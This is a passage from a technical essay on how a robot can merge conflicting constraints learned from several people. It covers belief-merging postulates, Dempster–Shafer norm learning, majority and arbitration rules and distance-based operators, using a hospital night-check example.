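An agile robot that adopted the sluggish car's constraint would avoid places where it could drive safely. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each kind of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every one of these constraints forbids. Every tube contains the trees, so the overlap of the tubes approximates the trees. Qadri and colleagues have not yet tested this approach.

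The suggestion is to forbid only what everyone forbids, which is the opposite of keeping every prohibition. This is sensible when people share a constraint but differ in ability. For example, if nobody may wake the patient and Ada never enters because her trolley is noisy, a quiet robot could enter without breaking the shared rule. But if Ada, Ben and Cleo really have the prohibitions in version 1, this approach would rule out only 111, and the robot could ignore each person's actual objection.

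If people's forbidden regions differ only because their dynamics differ, the regions share a common core and are larger for people with less control. Dynamics alone therefore cannot explain a conflict between two people whose forbidden regions do not overlap.

### Different contexts

A conflict can also arise because the inference dropped the conditions under which a rule applies. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017), 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or a boardroom, and listed what one is supposed to do there. Among the seven most common answers for each scene, 95% appeared for that scene only. In a second experiment with 360 people, everyone who judged talking in the boardroom said it was permitted, but only 42% said the same of the library. A robot that ignored the location would treat what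 is mostly a difference between rooms as a disagreement about talking.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) holds that two norms can conflict only in contexts where both apply. It also shows that some apparent conflicts disappear once the logic is clear. For example, "you must cook" and "helping to cook is optional" are compatible, because a person can fulfil the duty to cook without helping anyone else.

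For the night check, suppose Ada stays out only when the patient is asleep, Ben avoids the camera only when there are visitors, and Cleo avoids the phone only when the patient has a headache. The three bans then clash only on nights when all three conditions hold. If each condition holds on half of the nights, independently of the others, the bans clash on one night in eight.

If a conflict disappears when the robot sorts the demonstrations by situation, that suggests a missing context. But this can happen by accident, because no two nights are identical and sorting by enough details can make any conflict disappear. The evidence is stronger if the same person behaves differently when the condition changes. For example, if Ada enters when the patient is awake and stays out when the patient is asleep, whether the patient is asleep probably matters to her.

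People also change their rules over time. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, built an agent that can handle later exceptions, such as when a woman forbids sharing her medical records and then allows her husband to know her prescriptions. It answered correctly in all 1,536 synthetic test dialogues about sharing people's preferences. When a person has said nothing about sharing some information, the agent assumes they forbid it, although Olson and colleagues think the opposite default is more reasonable for acts such as walking or sitting. The agent follows one person's norms at a time and does not weigh them against other people's.

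### Disagreement about values

If people with the same abilities do the same task in the same situation, and each refuses to do what the others do despite having good reason to do it, they probably disagree about what is acceptable. Demonstrations rarely meet all of these conditions, so the robot may have to ask the people.

What people say about a rule and what they do are different kinds of evidence. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, record how common a behaviour is separately from whether people approve of it, so a system can learn both that people sometimes steal and that they should not. Ben might break a rule he believes in when he is tired, or avoid the camera only because his employer requires it. His answers can also be unreliable, since he may say what his employer wants to hear, or exaggerate if he knows how the robot will use them.

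### Witnesses to one standard, or parties with claims

How a robot should handle people's constraints depends on whether it needs them as evidence about one standard or as claims each person makes for themselves. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are nurses, and the robot is using their constraints to learn what a particular patient objects to. If the patient accepts at least one method, at least one of the nurses is mistaken. If Ada, Ben and Cleo are instead three patients who share the room, all three can be right about what they themselves object to.

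Konieczny and Pino Pérez discuss the same distinction as one between belief merging and goal merging. The usual postulates seem reasonable for both, and as of 2011, nobody had proposed others that would distinguish them. They differ in purpose. Merging may aim to discover the true state of the world or to represent the group as well as possible. For goals, only the second aim makes much sense, because there is no "true goal" to discover.

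The two views lead to different treatment of a minority. If ninety nurses say the patient accepts the camera and ten say otherwise, the ten are probably wrong, and setting their view aside does little harm. If ten of a hundred residents object to a camera in their shared lounge, being outnumbered is not evidence that they are mistaken about their own objection. The robot would need some other reason to override them, such as a fair procedure or an urgent need.

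The distinction also affects how much weight the robot should give each person. The robot can reasonably listen more to a nurse who knows the patient well, but being a poor judge of other people's wishes doesn't weaken a resident's claim.

A single profile can contain constraints that depend on a matter of fact, such as whether the camera's light wakes people, and constraints that don't, such as whether a resident must accept being filmed. Methods that look for one shared set of constraints treat everything the demonstrators provide as evidence about the same facts.

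### When a majority of witnesses is right

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting a majority of witnesses. It concerns a yes-or-no question on which each person is independently right with the same probability p, where p is more than one half. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. For 11 people with p = 0.7, the majority is right if at least six are:

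P = Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 11. So the majority is right about 92% of the time, although each person is right only 70% of the time.

Shared errors weaken this result. Suppose all 11 people are right or wrong together half the time and judge independently the other half. Each is still right with probability 0.7, but the majority is now right only about 81% of the time. Adding more people cannot raise this above 85%.

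Inferred constraints are likely to share errors if one algorithm produces them all. If the robot's model overestimates how convenient the camera is, everyone who leaves the camera off will appear to forbid its use. A unanimous result would then mostly reflect the model's mistake. Errors from gaps in one person's demonstrations are more likely to be independent, though colleagues with the same routine may have the same gaps.

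Constraint inference also reports false prohibitions more often than it misses real ones. Suppose it detects 95% of real prohibitions but wrongly reports a prohibition for 60% of permitted behaviours that people seldom try. If these errors are independent across 11 people, a majority rule would wrongly forbid such a behaviour about 75% of the time. Requiring nine of the 11 to forbid it would reduce this to about 12%, and the robot would still recognise about 98% of the real prohibitions. The right threshold for witnesses therefore depends on the error rates and need not be one half.

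Condorcet's theorem requires each person to answer yes or no. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe an extension that allows many alternatives and lets each person name several as possibly correct. Under its assumptions, the best method is approval voting, which chooses the alternative that the most people named.

A permitted set has the right form for this method because it contains the strings a person accepts. Entering alone, the camera alone and the phone alone tie in both versions, with two approvals each in version 1 and one each in version 2. More witnesses might break these ties. But the result assumes that exactly one alternative is correct, and a patient may accept several ways of doing the check. The result is therefore better suited to finding the method the patient most wants than to finding which methods are permitted.

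### Witnesses of unequal or unknown reliability

If the robot knows how reliable each witness is, it can weight their answers. For independent witnesses and a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a witness who is right with probability p a weight of ln(p/(1−p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of about 0.4. One 90% witness therefore outweighs five 60% witnesses, but not six.

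Weights are harder to justify when people supply their own. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that a given weight must mean the same thing for every source. This may be true of identical sensors, but it is unrealistic for people, because one person's "very important" may be another's "fairly important".

The robot often does not know which people are more reliable. In *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, Liberatore (2022) argues that treating everyone as equally reliable is justified only when merging preferences. In Liberatore's example, two sources score three scenarios by how unlikely each is, and the merging rule picks the scenario with the lowest total.

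| Scenario | First source | Second source | Total with equal weights | Total if the first source counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, B is the only winner. If the robot learns that the first source is twice as reliable, B and C tie. The robot can now conclude less about the world despite knowing more about the sources, which suggests that its earlier confidence in B came from assuming the sources were equally reliable.

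Liberatore considers every possible weighting and keeps each scenario that wins under at least one of them. If the rule counts only whether each source accepts a scenario, and not how far the scenario is from what the source accepts, the result is the set of scenarios that satisfy μ together with a group of compatible constraints to which no other constraint could be added without creating a conflict.

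In version 1, any two people's constraints form such a group, so the result is entering alone, the camera alone or the phone alone. If ten more witnesses joined Ada in forbidding entry, entering would break 11 people's rules, and counting everyone equally would exclude it. Liberatore's rule would keep it, because Ben and Cleo might be more reliable than the other 11 combined. A majority can prevail again if there is a limit on how much more reliable one source can be than another.

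In a related case, one witness is fully reliable, but the robot cannot tell which one. Liberatore describes a patient with breathing problems who sees a heart specialist, a lung specialist and an allergist. Whoever specialises in the actual illness is probably right about everything, but nobody yet knows which illness it is. The merged result should contain only scenarios that at least one doctor considers possible, as long as at least one doctor's opinion is consistent with μ.

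Liberatore's approach is cautious for beliefs, since a robot that considers more scenarios possible claims to know less about the world. But it could be reckless for permissions, where a larger set lets the robot do more. If the robot keeps "enter" because Ben and Cleo might be the reliable witnesses, it has learned only that entering might be acceptable. It should treat the result as a list of possibilities, not as permission to choose freely among them.

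### Combining reports with belief and plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory combines uncertain reports while keeping a lack of evidence separate from evidence against something. Several systems use it to learn norms from many people. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (Olson and Forbus, 2024) applies it to statements about what people should do, and assumes that a group regards each behaviour as exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible.

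Each report distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of these answers. "You don't have to wear shoes" puts mass on the set {optional, impermissible}, because it does not settle which of the two applies. If the listener trusts the speaker only to degree 0.9, the remaining 0.1 goes to the set of all three answers, meaning that the report provides no information. Belief and plausibility are then

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

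Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

where m(B) is the mass on B. Belief measures the evidence that supports A, and plausibility measures all the evidence that does not contradict it. If the robot knows nothing about the camera, the belief that it is impermissible is 0 and the plausibility is 1. A robot that stored only a yes or no would have to guess.

Olson and Forbus imagine a visitor to an island whose friend Mary says that people there do not have to wear shoes in public. The visitor trusts this report to degree 0.9. Later a barista, Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put on shoes. Because he seems to be under pressure, the visitor trusts his report only to degree 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for each pair of possibilities:

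| | Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Demarcus: no information (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary: not obligatory (0.9) | contradiction, 0.27 | not obligatory, 0.63 |
| Mary: no information (0.1) | obligatory, 0.03 | no information, 0.07 |

The rule discards the contradictory 0.27 and divides everything else by the remaining 0.73. The belief that shoes are not obligatory is 0.63/0.73, or about 0.86, and its plausibility is (0.63 + 0.07)/0.73, or about 0.96. Olson and Forbus accept a norm when the average of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.91, so the visitor concludes that the islanders do not require shoes.

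The paper corrects two weaknesses in Dempster's rule. The original rule would ignore Demarcus if the visitor trusted Mary completely, so the corrected rule always leaves some doubt about each speaker. The original would also make the visitor more confident after hearing the same report twice, so the corrected rule counts each piece of evidence once. The paper proves that the corrected rule has the intended properties but does not test it on people. The rule also needs an estimate of each speaker's reliability, which is based on how often the listener would be truthful in the same situation. The paper acknowledges that an artificial agent has no such experience at first.

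A larger conflict shows how strongly the rule favours one answer. In Olson and Forbus's 2021 paper, a system receives five statements about eating on a bus and gives each a trust level of 0.9. Two make eating optional, two forbid it and one requires it. The combined belief is about 0.48 for optional, 0.48 for impermissible and 0.04 for obligatory. If a sixth speaker, trusted equally, also forbade eating, the belief in "impermissible" would rise to about 0.90. That is just enough for the system to accept it as the norm, even though only three of the six speakers would have forbidden eating.

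Such a jump can be correct when independent witnesses report a single fact, since each additional reliable report is strong evidence. It is a poor summary of six parties who disagree, because it discards their disagreement as noise. In the 2021 paper's experiments, the system recognised all 100 sentences that expressed norms, mistook only four of 135 others for norms, and answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But where the training sentences conflicted, Olson and Forbus set a broader answer as the correct one, such as "permissible" when one sentence said people can eat in the kitchen and another said they should, so the experiments do not settle how well the system handles disagreement.

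Sarathy and colleagues use a different update that preserves division better. For each new person's answers d, the system takes a weighted average of its old belief in a norm N and the belief that d supports:

Bel_new(N) = p₁ · Bel_old(N) + p₂ · Bel(N | d), with p₁ + p₂ = 1

It updates plausibility in the same way. They tested this on the answers from their second experiment, with a simulated agent that moved from a library into a boardroom. The agent's interval from belief to plausibility for "talking is permitted in the library" ended at 0.27 to 0.64, which includes the proportion of people who had said yes (0.42). The interval for drinking in the library stayed at 0 to 1, as the agent had no data on it.

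A second agent was unsure which room it was in when it was near the boardroom door, so it counted some observations towards both rooms. Its interval for talking in the library was narrower, at 0.57 to 0.78, but did not include the true value of 0.42. A narrow interval shows that the agent has used a lot of evidence, but some of that evidence may come from another context.

These methods estimate what a group believes, which helps predict how people will behave or react. In the 2024 paper, Olson and Forbus warn against using the results to guide an AI system's actions without separate moral limits, because a group's norms can be wrong.

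## The postulates a merging rule is asked to satisfy

Researchers in belief merging first list conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable merging operator should meet, and then look for operators that meet them. They wrote the postulates mainly for combining information from equally reliable sources, so a designer who wants to merge prohibitions has to check whether each one still makes sense.

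### How the list came about

An early approach pooled everyone's statements and, if they conflicted, looked for maximal consistent subsets. As in Liberatore's rule, these are groups of compatible statements to which no other statement can be added without a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Ginsberg in 1986, and Baral and colleagues extended it to several databases in the early 1990s. But the method ignores how many sources hold a view. In the encyclopedia's example, it cannot decide whether a vaccine works in people over 65, although three experts think it does and only one disagrees.

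Revesz, and then Liberatore and Schaerf, studied arbitration, which combines two sources and treats them as equally credible. Liberatore and Schaerf's postulates covered only two sources. Lin and Mendelzon introduced the first postulate that lets the more popular view prevail. In 1998 Konieczny and Pino Pérez brought majority and arbitration into one framework for any number of sources, and soon afterwards they added the integrity constraint μ. Their list of postulates is now standard.

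### The nine postulates

Konieczny and Pino Pérez state the postulates for logical formulas, but the postulates translate directly to permitted sets. Below, E is a profile, K is one person's permitted set, and μ is the set of behaviours that satisfy the fixed requirement. Δμ(E) is the merged permitted set, and E₁ ⊔ E₂ is the combined profile of two groups. The symbol ∅ means the empty set, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The postulates assume that each person accepts at least one behaviour.

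| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| IC0 | Δμ(E) ⊆ μ | The result satisfies the fixed requirement. |
| IC1 | If μ ≠ ∅, then Δμ(E) ≠ ∅ | If μ can be met, something is permitted. |
| IC2 | If K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ ∩ μ ≠ ∅, then Δμ(E) equals it | If some behaviours satisfy everyone and μ, the result is exactly those behaviours. |
| IC3 | If E₁ ≡ E₂ and μ₁ = μ₂, then Δμ₁(E₁) = Δμ₂(E₂) | Profiles with the same permitted sets, each occurring equally often, give the same result. |
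| IC4 | If K₁ ⊆ μ and K₂ ⊆ μ, then Δμ({K₁, K₂}) overlaps K₁ if and only if it overlaps K₂ | Merging two people's sets favours neither person. |
| IC5 | Δμ(E₁) ∩ Δμ(E₂) ⊆ Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) | If two groups would each permit a behaviour, so does the combined group. |
| IC6 | If Δμ(E₁) ∩ Δμ(E₂) ≠ ∅, then Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂) ⊆ Δμ(E₁) ∩ Δμ(E₂) | If the two groups' results overlap, the combined group permits nothing else. |
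| IC7 | Δμ₁(E) ∩ μ₂ ⊆ Δμ₁∩μ₂(E) | A permitted behaviour stays permitted when the options narrow, as long as it is still available. |
| IC8 | If Δμ₁(E) ∩ μ₂ ≠ ∅, then Δμ₁∩μ₂(E) ⊆ Δμ₁(E) ∩ μ₂ | If any permitted behaviour is still available, narrowing the options permits nothing new. |

IC0 and IC1 suit learned constraints well. In the night check, keeping every prohibition left the robot with no instruction, and IC1 rules that out. As a result, the robot will sometimes do what someone forbids. A designer who would rather have it stop and ask for help has to include that as a behaviour and make sure μ allows it.

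### One ranking behind every rule

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that a merging rule satisfies all nine postulates exactly when it works by ranking. For each profile E there is a ranking ≤_E of all behaviours, with ties allowed, and the rule permits the best-ranked behaviours that satisfy μ:

Δμ(E) = min(μ, ≤_E)

Here "min" picks the behaviours with the best rank. The rankings must also meet some conditions, and a system of rankings that does so is called a syncretic assignment:

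- Behaviours that everyone accepts tie with one another and rank above all others.
- Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
- With two people, for any behaviour that one accepts, the other accepts some behaviour that ranks at least as high.
- If two groups both rank one behaviour at least as high as another, so does the combined group. If one of the groups ranks it strictly higher, the combined group does too.

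IC0, IC1, IC7 and IC8 follow from picking the top of a fixed ranking, and the other five postulates follow from the conditions. We can recover the ranking from a rule by setting μ to contain just two behaviours at a time. The behaviour the rule permits ranks higher, and if it permits both, they tie. The eight strings of the night check form 28 such pairs, and IC7 and IC8 ensure that the 28 results fit into one ranking without cycles.

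The theorem is useful to a designer because one ranking covers every possible μ. If the phone line fails, the robot can take the best behaviour still available without merging again. The designer can also check the ranking for absurdities before the robot acts on it.

However, the theorem doesn't determine which ranking to use. A permitted set records only which behaviours a person accepts, so any order among the rejected ones has to come from the designer's assumptions. The merged set also contains only the best-ranked behaviours, so it excludes a close second even if everyone could tolerate it.

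Liberatore objects to IC8 when nobody knows how reliable the sources are. In version 1 of the night check, Liberatore's rule keeps each of the three methods used alone. Suppose a fault then links the camera and the phone, so the robot can use them only together. The available behaviours are now 100, 011 and 111. IC8 allows only 100, because only 100 was permitted before. Liberatore's rule also permits 011, since Ada might be more reliable than Ben and Cleo combined. Liberatore proves that no ranking can reproduce this kind of merging in general, and concludes that the problem is IC8. The objection is weaker if Ada, Ben and Cleo are making claims of their own, because 011 breaks two people's rules and 100 breaks only one.

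### When everyone's constraints are compatible

IC2 requires the agent to keep every prohibition whenever doing so leaves at least one behaviour permitted. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 behaviours. If the demonstrators' constraints and μ together permit only one of them, the merged set must contain only that one. None of the nine postulates rules this out, because their only requirement on the size of the result is that it not be empty.

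*On Consensus in Belief Merging* (Schwind and Marquis, 2018) defends IC2 as essential and argues that a group whose members don't contradict one another should know at least as much as each member does. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example in which one source believes that b implies c and another believes b, so the group can infer c even though neither source can alone.

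That argument is about knowledge, where it helps to rule out more possibilities. When the possibilities are a robot's actions, ruling out more of them means the robot is allowed to do less, and some may be ruled out only because a constraint was inferred wrongly. There is still a good case for IC2 if the constraints are accurate, because a robot that can respect everyone's rules has no obvious reason to break any of them.

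Even then, IC2 can make the result change abruptly. Suppose μ leaves only entering and phoning, and nobody accepts anything else.

| People in the profile | Permitted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 99 who accept both, and Ada, who accepts only phoning | phoning | IC2 |
| The same 100, and Ben, who accepts only entering | both | IC1 and IC4 give both for Ada and Ben, and IC5 extends this to everyone |
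| The same 101, and one more person who accepts only entering | entering | IC6 |

Ben adds a prohibition when he joins, yet the robot is allowed to do more than before. If one more person sides with Ben, Ada's ban on entering has no effect, although it was binding on everyone before those two people joined. The 99 others accepted both methods throughout.

### Wording, identity and evidence

Methods based on maximal consistent subsets can violate IC3 because they can give different results for the same rules written differently. To adapt the encyclopedia's example, suppose Ada has two rules, "stay out of the room" and "keep the camera off", and Dan insists that the camera be on. Both maximal consistent subsets include Ada's rule about the room. If Ada instead writes "stay out of the room and keep the camera off" as one sentence, one subset contains that sentence and the other contains only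 Dan's rule. Her ban on entering is then no longer guaranteed, although nobody objected to it.

IC3 is natural for constraints inferred from behaviour, because the demonstrators never put them into words. For rules learned from text, it can discard useful information. Separate sentences may show which prohibitions a person would give up independently, and a stated reason may show whether Ben avoids the camera for privacy or because the picture is poor. To use this information, a designer has to turn it into extra features before merging, such as whether the robot stores the pictures.

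IC3 also makes people interchangeable. *Beyond IC Postulates*, by Haret, Pfandler and Woltran, translates properties of voting rules into belief merging and checks which ones follow from the nine postulates. Anonymity does, which means the result doesn't depend on who holds which view. A rule that satisfies IC3 therefore cannot give the patient's objection to the camera more weight than a visiting nurse's. The designer could write the patient's objection into μ, but then it would override everyone else's constraints. A less drastic option would be to enter the patient's constraints in the profile several times to give them more weight.

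IC4 requires equal treatment of two people even if the robot knows one of them much better. Suppose it has watched Ada for 300 nights, including several when the phone was out of order, and Ben for only three. If the result includes something Ada accepts, it must also include something Ben accepts. This is attractive when both sets are accurate, but Ben's inferred set probably contains many false prohibitions, so IC4 may not protect what he actually accepts. It would be better to drop the doubtful prohibitions from his set before merging.

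IC4 also has a technical gap, since it applies only if both permitted sets lie inside μ. In the night check, Ada, Ben and Cleo all accept doing nothing (000), which μ excludes, so IC4 protects none of them unless the designer first removes 000 from their sets.

### Subgroups and newcomers

IC5 and IC6 let a hospital merge constraints one ward at a time. If two wards' results overlap, the combined result for both wards is exactly that overlap, so neither ward has to share its members' individual constraints. If the results don't overlap, the postulates don't determine the combined result, and the program needs the full profile.

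Ward size makes no difference when the wards' results overlap. If the merged set from 90 nurses allows entering, using the camera and phoning, and the set from two other nurses allows only phoning, then the robot may only phone. A single newcomer can also narrow the result. If S is any non-empty part of the current result, adding one person who accepts exactly S reduces the result to S. Haret and colleagues call this property resolvability, and it follows from the nine postulates.

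Resolvability is a serious weakness for learned constraints, although Haret and colleagues present it as a useful way to settle ties. Suppose a robot has merged the constraints of 1,000 people into a set that permits 60 behaviours. It then watches one more person, who phones every night, and wrongly infers that this person forbids everything else. If phoning and doing nothing else is one of the 60 behaviours, it becomes the only one permitted, even if the 60 were a compromise among people whose constraints conflicted.

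Schwind and Marquis consider IC6 too strong, for a different reason. They propose a consensus postulate, which requires that if a person accepts anything that satisfies μ, the result includes something that person accepts. They prove that no rule can satisfy this postulate together with IC2 and IC6. The example of Ada and the 99 others shows why, since the last step permits only entering, which Ada rejects. They keep IC2 and give up IC6.

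Consensus makes sense for their purpose, which is to let each person add the merged beliefs to their own without giving anything up. As a rule for permissions, it would protect Ada much less, because the merged set would allow the robot to phone but also to enter every night. Schwind and Marquis also show that, combined with IC0 and IC8, the consensus postulate makes the merged set very large whenever people disagree, because the set then contains every behaviour that any maximal compatible group could agree on.

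A milder change is to replace IC5 and IC6 with conditions that apply only when there is some behaviour that every individual, taken alone, would permit. Haret and colleagues mention this variant, whose operators are called pre-IC operators. Newcomers could then no longer count on narrowing a compromise to the part they accept, unless everyone's constraints are compatible.

### Majority and arbitration

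Konieczny and Pino Pérez add two optional postulates. The majority postulate (Maj) requires that, for any groups E₁ and E₂, there is some number n such that

Δμ(E₁ ⊔ E₂ⁿ) ⊆ Δμ(E₂)

where E₂ⁿ is E₂ repeated n times. In other words, a view prevails if enough people hold it. The postulate does not fix how many are enough.

Because of the ⊆, the larger group can impose its prohibitions but cannot force the rule to permit everything it accepts. Even if the 99 people who accept both entering and phoning became 99 million, Ada's ban would still bind the robot until someone forbade phoning. Haret and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying the nine postulates can always permit what more than half of the people would permit. In their example, two people accept both available behaviours and a third accepts only one. A majority accepts each behaviour, but IC2 leaves only the one that all three accept.

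When constraints conflict, any rule that satisfies the nine postulates must follow the majority in some cases. Suppose 51 people accept only entering, 50 accept only phoning, and no other behaviour is possible. Merging the constraints of one person from each side allows both behaviours, by IC1 and IC4. Merging 50 such pairs still allows both, by IC5. The one remaining person accepts only entering, so adding that person's constraints leaves only entering, by IC6.

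This is reasonable if the 101 people are independent witnesses to what one patient would accept, but much harder to justify if they are residents speaking for themselves, since the 50 lose everything by one vote. *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2020) develops the witness view, treating each person's beliefs as a noisy signal of the true state of the world. A proportional rule would give each group influence in line with its size, but *Proportional Belief Merging* (Haret, 2020) reports that current approaches to proportionality in social choice theory are incompatible with the standard postulates.

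The arbitration postulate (Arb) favours middle options. It is easiest to state in terms of rankings. Suppose the first person ranks x above y, the second ranks x above z, and y and z tie for the two of them together. Then the pair must rank x above both y and z. The version for permitted sets is

This postulate applies under three conditions. The first is that Δμ₁({K₁}) = Δμ₂({K₂}), and the second is that neither of μ₁ and μ₂ contains the other. The third is that when the only available behaviours are those in exactly one of μ₁ and μ₂, the two people together permit all of them. If all three conditions hold, then merging both people's constraints over the behaviours in either set must give the same result as each person gave alone, so Δμ₁∪μ₂({K₁, K₂}) = Δμ₁({K₁}).

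For example, suppose the robot can leave the room dark, switch on a dim light or switch on a bright one. Ada accepts only darkness and Ben accepts only bright light. If Ada prefers dim light to bright, Ben prefers dim light to darkness, and the rule ranks darkness and bright light equally for the pair, then the robot must choose dim light.

But both people forbid dim light, so the robot breaks two rules when it could have broken only one. Whether that is a good compromise depends on their reasons. Dim light may do less harm than bright light if Ada objects because light wakes the patient, but it may be no better than darkness if Ben needs bright light to read a monitor. Arbitration therefore suits constraints that can be broken to varying degrees, and the permitted sets alone don't show which constraints those are.

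### Prohibitions that everyone shares

The dim light example shows that the nine postulates and Arb do not guarantee that the robot will avoid a behaviour everyone forbids, though it seems obvious that it should. In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis distinguish two kinds of unanimity. Unanimity on behaviours, which already follows from IC2, requires the result to include any behaviour that satisfies μ and that everyone accepts. Unanimity on prohibitions requires the result to exclude any behaviour that everyone rejects, provided at least one person accepts something that satisfies μ.

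They prove that unanimity on prohibitions is equivalent to a disjunction postulate (Disj):

If (K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ) ∩ μ ≠ ∅, then Δμ(E) ⊆ K₁ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ

Disj is independent of the nine postulates, since some rules that satisfy all nine also satisfy Disj and others do not. It requires the ranking to place every behaviour that somebody accepts above every behaviour that nobody accepts.

Everaere and colleagues would require Disj when several physicians each recommend a prescription for the same patient, because mixing the prescriptions could be harmful. They would avoid Disj when John and Mary plan an evening together. John wants sushi and a film, and Mary wants risotto and the theatre. Sushi followed by the theatre is a sensible compromise, but Disj rules it out because neither of them proposed it.

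The physicians are a better comparison for hard constraints than John and Mary. John and Mary have preferences, and each can enjoy half of the evening, but a robot that follows half of each person's safety rules may not be following any safe procedure. Disj also excludes some behaviours that people reject for different reasons. In version 1 of the night check, for example, no two people share a rule, but Disj still excludes 111 because using all three methods breaks everyone's rules.

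Disj gives no such protection if nobody accepts any behaviour that satisfies μ. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all forbid entering, the camera and the phone, and also waking the patient. The robot has to break one of the first three prohibitions, but it could still avoid waking the patient. Disj does not require it to, because μ rules out everything that anyone accepts. A designer who wants to keep the shared ban on waking the patient has to protect it separately, for instance by adding it to μ.

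Everaere and colleagues show that if a designer enforces Disj by adding "somebody must accept it" to μ, instead of defining a new operator, the resulting rule may fail IC1, IC5 and IC6, even when the original rule satisfies all nine postulates. IC1 fails when nobody accepts anything in μ, because the enlarged requirement is then impossible to meet. IC5 and IC6 can fail because the added requirement depends on who is in the group.

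### Voting properties and impossible behaviours

Haret and colleagues' results offer some support for the original list. Eleven of the properties they examined follow from it, including a participation property and the absence of a dictator. The participation property means that any behaviours in the current result that a newcomer accepts stay in the result when the newcomer joins.

The nine postulates do not imply neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all features alike. A rule can therefore satisfy all nine and still count a breach of privacy as more serious than a noisy phone call. This is useful to a designer who has good grounds for such a judgement, but the postulates provide no way to check that judgement.

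Duplicate features cause more trouble, because adding one can change the merged result. In one of Haret and colleagues' examples, three reviewers decide which of three papers to accept, and one standard operator leaves a tie between accepting papers 1 and 2 and accepting papers 1 and 3. Adding a second feature that always has the same value as "accept paper 1" breaks the tie in favour of paper 2. Learned features could easily overlap like this, for example if one records that the camera is on and another that its indicator light is on.

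In *Borda, Cancellation and Belief Merging*, Everaere, Fellah and colleagues (2021) use another condition, cancellation, to characterise the operator that permits the behaviours accepted by the most people. The condition comes from the theory of the Borda voting rule.

Konieczny, Marquis and Schwind, in *Belief Base Rationalization for Propositional Merging*, ask whether behaviours that μ excludes should influence the result. In their example, a bulb is lit exactly when two switches are in the same position, and it is lit now. One source reports that the first switch is off, and another reports that both are on. A common rule counts how many features separate each possibility from the closest case each source accepts, then picks the possibility with the lowest total. "Both off" scores 0 + 2 = 2 and "both on" scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the rule concludes that both are on. But "both on" scores 1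 against the first source only because that source's report allows the first switch to be off and the second on, which is impossible while the bulb is lit. If that case is removed, the two possibilities tie at 2.

Their independence condition (Ind) therefore requires that removing impossible behaviours from everyone's sets make no difference:

Δμ(K₁, …, Kₙ) = Δμ(K₁ ∩ μ, …, Kₙ ∩ μ)

The case for it is strongest when μ describes physical laws. When μ describes a duty, people's willingness to accept an excluded behaviour may still reveal something about what they want. In the night check, all three people would accept the robot doing nothing, which suggests that it should do as little as it can.

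The rule that added up the differences for the switches can give a worse result if the designer first removes 000 from everyone's set. In version 1, entering alone (100) satisfies Ben and Cleo and is one change away from 000, which Ada accepts, so its total is 1. Entering with the camera on (110) satisfies only Cleo and is one change away from a behaviour Ada accepts and one change away from a behaviour Ben accepts, so its total is 2. Once 000 is removed, the nearest behaviours to 100 that Ada accepts are 010 and 001, each two changes away. Now 100 and 110 tie at 2, so the robot may choose 110 and break two people's rules when it could have broken only one.

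An operator can satisfy the independence condition without producing this outcome. Konieczny and colleagues show that the operator that permits the behaviours most people accept satisfies the condition and all nine postulates. Two people accept 100 and only one accepts 110, so this operator ranks 100 above 110 whether or not 000 stays in the sets.

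## Choosing a merging operator, with the results compared on one case

Many operators satisfy the nine postulates, so a designer still has to choose one. Most of these operators treat a behaviour that a person rejects as less bad the closer it is to one the person accepts.

### From distances to a ranking

A distance-based operator starts with a distance d between behaviours. The only requirements are that d(x, y) equals d(y, x), and that d(x, y) is zero exactly when x and y are the same. The usual choice is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two behaviours differ, so 110 and 011 are 2 apart. The drastic distance is 0 if two behaviours are the same and 1 otherwise.

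The distance from a behaviour x to a person's permitted set K is the distance to the nearest behaviour that person accepts:

d(x, K) = min over y in K of d(x, y)

It is 0 if the person accepts x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets it as the person's dissatisfaction with x. An aggregation function then combines everyone's distances into one score, and the operator permits the behaviours with the best score among those that satisfy μ. There are four common functions:

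- Sum adds the distances.
- Maximum uses only the largest distance.
- Leximax lists each behaviour's distances from largest to smallest. It compares the largest ones, moves to the next largest if they tie, and so on. Lower is better.
- Leximin lists them from smallest to largest and compares the smallest ones first. Lower is again better.

*The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) traces the sum and maximum operators to Revesz and leximax to Konieczny and Pino Pérez. Everaere and colleagues added leximin in their work on disjunctive merging. Researchers still draw on this family of operators, for example in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026).

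### The night check with five people

Suppose the robot has learned the night check from five people. Three accept only entering the room, without the camera or phone (100). The other two accept only the camera and phone together, without entering (011). As before, μ requires the robot to use at least one method. The table uses the Hamming distance.

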